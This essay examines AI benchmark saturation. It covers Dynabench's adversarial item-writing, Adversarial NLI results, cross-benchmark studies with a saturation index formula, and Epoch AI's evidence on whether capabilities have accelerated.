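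The benchmarks' makers share the blame for the broad names on the relabelled chart. GLUE stands for General Language Understanding Evaluation, so Our World in Data's label "Language understanding" comes almost directly from the benchmark's name. The problem is widespread. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Measuring what matters* reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that about half test abstract qualities such as "reasoning" without a clear, agreed definition.

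There is also a good case for relabelling the benchmarks. Few TIME readers will know what HellaSwag or Switchboard is, and a chart of twelve unfamiliar names would tell them almost nothing. Even those who looked them up would often find descriptions as broad as the new labels.

But the translation could describe the task instead of the ability. "Reading handwritten digits" is as easy to understand as "Handwriting recognition", and "School maths word problems" is clearer than "Math problem-solving". Our World in Data came close with "Reading comprehension with unanswerable questions", which is clumsy but gives readers some idea of what the models had to do.

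## Whether benchmarks saturate faster and whether dynamic ones last longer

Dynabench was meant to solve the problem shown in the 2021 figure by adding new items as models improved. In *Dynaboard* (2021), which announced the companion scoring system, Facebook AI promised "steadily evolving benchmarks that won't saturate". Kiela and colleagues wrote only that such data sets may last longer.

### How people write items to fool a model

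Adversarial NLI, a data set from 2020, supplied the first three rounds of Dynabench's inference task. NLI stands for natural language inference, which means judging whether a statement follows from a passage. A round works like this:

1. Researchers choose a target model and a set of passages.
2. An annotator gets a passage and a label: the new statement must follow from the passage, contradict it, or do neither. The annotator writes a statement that fits the label but might lead the model to pick another one.
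3. The model answers at once. On Dynabench, the annotator also sees the model's probabilities and can check which words influenced the answer most.
4. If the model is wrong, the annotator can explain why the label is right and suggest why the model failed. Other people then check the item.
5. Researchers train a stronger model on the new items and start the next round against it.

In the first round, annotators targeted a single model, BERT-Large, trained on two older inference data sets, SNLI and MultiNLI. In the next two rounds, they targeted a group of stronger models also trained on the earlier adversarial items. Models that scored over 90% on SNLI and MultiNLI scored no higher than 50% on those two rounds, where guessing among the three labels would give about 33%.

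Kiela and colleagues measured progress with the validated model error rate, which is the number of confirmed model errors divided by the number of items people wrote. Their 2021 figures were:

| Task | Rounds | Items | Validated model error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference between sentences | 4 | 170,294 | 33.24% |
| Question answering | 2 | 36,406 | 33.74% |
| Sentiment analysis | 3 | 19,975 | 35.00% |
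| Hate speech detection | 4 | 41,255 | 43.90% |

They took these rates as clear proof that language processing was far from solved. The rates show that people could still fool good models with items that other people considered valid, but not how often the models failed on ordinary text, because the annotators were trying to cause errors. The rates also depend on the annotators' skill. The hate speech team hired and trained its own analysts, which may partly explain why its rate is the highest. The target models and interfaces also differed, so Kiela and colleagues warn against comparing the tasks.

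The inference figure is also puzzling because it pools four rounds, yet the same authors write that online workers' success rate fell below one in ten in the later rounds of Adversarial NLI. They do not reconcile the two numbers.

Plotting the model-fooling items on a chart like the 2021 figure would also be unfair. The target model got every one of them wrong, and the people who checked them agreed with the label, so the model would start at 0% and people would be close to 100%, however small the real difference between them was.

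Hate speech detection provides better evidence that the method improves models. The team trained its first model on 470,000 statements and retrained it after each round. Annotators found the later models harder to fool. The final model also scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests, beating the models HateCheck's makers had presented.

### Objections to dynamic benchmarks

The first objection is that items written to fool a model are unnatural. Kiela and colleagues reply that a model trained on a mixture of adversarial and ordinary questions kept its performance on the ordinary ones, and sometimes improved slightly. They also found that workers who edited a sentence from a real review produced more varied language than workers who wrote from scratch. The second finding is more relevant to benchmarks, since mixing the training data doesn't make the test items more natural.

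Scores from different rounds are also not comparable. A later review, *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), warns that people who frequently change a test must be careful not to change the standard for success. Kiela and colleagues planned to have developers upload their models so that the platform could run old models on new items. The hate speech team similarly tested its successive models on every round. This works well as long as the old models remain available, but companies often withdraw commercial models after a few years.

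Adversarial items are also expensive. Each one in Adversarial NLI cost about $1.00 to write and validate, compared with about $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MultiNLI. The cost should rise as models improve, because annotators will need more attempts to write an item that fools the model. Kiela and colleagues accept that the items cost more, but argue that they could still be worth the money if they stay useful for longer. *YourBench* (2025), which proposes generating tests automatically, calls this kind of human curation expensive and slow to scale.

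### Did the adversarial data sets last?

The 2023 post claims without support that these data sets "remain far from solved." That would have been true of Adversarial NLI in 2021, when GPT-3 scored barely above chance with a few examples in its prompt, but there is little evidence for it today. Epoch AI's page *Adversarial NLI* describes the benchmark as a robust stress test but lists no scores, and results for the leading models are hard to find. *The ROI of Small Examples* (November 2026) still uses the third round as a test, but that doesn't show the round is hard, since researchers use easy tests too. Models have improved so much on nearly everything else that it would be surprising if they were still scoring 50%.

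Adversarial NLI is no longer a dynamic benchmark, so even a current score on it would be weak evidence about dynamic benchmarks. Once researchers publish a round, its items stay the same and can end up in training data. To test Facebook AI's promise, researchers would have to collect new rounds against current models.

Dynabench itself survived until at least mid-2025, but the evidence mostly concerns uses other than adversarial rounds. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) describes a contest to train language models on small amounts of text, which took all its submissions through Dynabench leaderboards. MLCommons' *Data-centric ML*, an undated page about the working group that now runs the platform, lists plans for three new tasks a year and improvements for experiments with large language models. The group was also still looking for sustainable funding. MLCommons' list of code repositories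 shows that Dynabench was updated on 25 July 2025. None of these records mentions a new adversarial round against a recent model.

Dynamic benchmarking has done better than the Dynabench platform itself, mainly in forms that cost less to run. *DeepFact* (2026) distinguishes benchmarks like Dynabench, where people look for a model's weaknesses, from those that update their questions as the world changes and those that generate new tasks from a repeatable recipe. LiveBench, for example, takes new questions from recent news and papers and keeps the latest ones private. This makes memorisation harder, but new questions are not necessarily more difficult, so models could still reach the top of the scale. *Agent Island* (2026) has models play games against each other, so the test should get harder as the opponents improve, without anyone paying people to write new questions. But a win against another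 model doesn't show how either compares with a person.

### What studies of many benchmarks found

The chart's twelve benchmarks are all famous. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, examined 3,765, using data from Papers with Code, the website that Contextual AI also credits. Only about half of the benchmarks had results from three or more dates. From the better-documented ones, the team sorted 1,079 curves by shape:

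- 460 rose fairly steadily.
- 378 rose early and then flattened.
- 241 stayed flat for a while and then jumped.

Early flattening was therefore common, but steady growth was more common. A curve can also flatten because methods stalled or researchers lost interest. The grouping doesn't account for release dates, so it can't show whether newer benchmarks flatten sooner than older ones.

Akhtar and colleagues studied fewer benchmarks in more detail. They started with 190 that appeared in 61 reports by large AI developers, kept those with clear scoring and enough recent results, and added others to fill gaps. The final 60 are all text benchmarks and include most of the language benchmarks on Kiela's chart.

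Their definition of saturation requires not only loss of discrimination but also top scores close to the highest achievable. The team does not use human scores at all, partly because so many human baselines are missing or unreliable. Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the uncertainty in that gap:

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n_eff]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

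saturation index = exp(−R²)

Here s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores, and n_eff is an "effective" number of test items, normally the square root of the actual number of items. The index is near 1 when the models' scores are too close to tell apart and near 0 when they are clearly separated.

Suppose the best model scores 90% and the fifth scores 88% on a test of 10,000 items. The effective size is 100, so the standard error is √[(0.09 + 0.1056)/100], or about 0.044. Dividing the 0.02 gap between the scores by the standard error gives an R of about 0.45. The index is then about 0.82, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high saturation.

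Using the square root of the number of items changes the result greatly. With all 10,000 items in the formula, the standard error would be about 0.0044, R would be about 4.5 and the index would be practically zero, so the same scores would show very low saturation. The team shrank the sizes because a few huge benchmarks would otherwise have had tiny standard errors and very low indices. When they tried the full sizes, the ranking of the benchmarks stayed similar, with a correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band out of five. The ranking is therefore much more reliable than any count of saturated benchmarks.

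The index also can't distinguish a test that models have mastered from one where they are stuck at a low score. Since the highest achievable score is usually unknown, Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far instead. Five models that all score about 30% can therefore produce as high an index as five that all score about 95%. The team acknowledges this and calls the first case stagnation.

With these settings, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those reached 0.9. Older benchmarks were somewhat more likely to be saturated (54.5% of those more than five years old, compared with 42.9% of those released in the past two years), but the trend was not statistically significant in this simple comparison. In a regression that included other benchmark features, age and test set size had the most consistent effects.

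The study covers a single point in time and doesn't measure how long each benchmark took to saturate, so it can't show whether saturation is speeding up. Over 40% of the newest group had already lost much of their ability to separate the top models. The difference between old and new benchmarks was modest, but that may be partly because of how the sample was chosen. Developers tend to stop reporting benchmarks that no longer separate their models, so the old ones still in use may be unusually durable.

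Larger tests had lower indices, but this is partly a result of the formula, because more items mean a smaller standard error and a larger R. Adding items is still sensible for anyone who wants to detect small differences between models.

Common safeguards, such as keeping questions private or asking for open-ended rather than multiple-choice answers, made no clear difference to how saturated benchmarks were. However, only eight of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a useful effect from privacy. Benchmarks made by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of a similar age. One of the durable benchmarks was BBH, which was also the exception in Contextual AI's post.

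Akhtar and colleagues recommend adding new items regularly and name Dynabench as an example of a design that resists saturation. The judgement is reasonable, but they did not test it. Their preprint lists Adversarial NLI and LiveBench among its 60 benchmarks, but none of its hypotheses compares dynamic benchmarks with static ones.

### Evidence on pace from 2025 and 2026

A different way to deal with saturation is to keep static tests and link them together. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, so researchers can replace an exhausted test without starting a new line. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) explains the method behind a similar index for mathematics. The probability that model i answers question j correctly is

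σ(aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ))

where θᵢ is the model's ability, bⱼ is the question's difficulty, aⱼ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Two models that took different tests can be compared if enough other models connect those tests. On the main index, Epoch AI puts GPT-5 Pro, from October 2025, at about 150 and GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 2026, at about 161.

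Epoch AI tested for acceleration by fitting several kinds of curve to early results and checking how well each predicted later ones. Progress had sped up on three of four measures: the Capabilities Index, the mathematics index, and the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate. The best description was that performance jumped when reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, arrived in 2024, and that these models then improved two to three times as fast as others. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models arrived.

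This is much better evidence of acceleration than Kiela's chart, but it covers a different period. The chart ends in 2023, before reasoning models appeared. The three accelerating measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers have concentrated their training. Epoch AI therefore cautions that progress in other areas may not have sped up as much.

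Human baselines are also a problem when people and models are placed on a common scale. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab treated groups of people as if they were models and placed them on a scale closely related to Epoch AI's. On technical and scientific tests, average people scored 0.55, skilled generalists 1.54 and experts in the relevant field 2.54, level with Gemini 2.5 Pro. But when the lab included every benchmark, average people ranked above the experts. Most of the average people's scores came from common-sense tests that are easy for people and were historically hard for AI, while skilled generalists had mostly taken difficult science tests. Most groups also had only two to four scores each. A single line for "human performance" is hard to defend when the order of the human groups depends on which tests they took.
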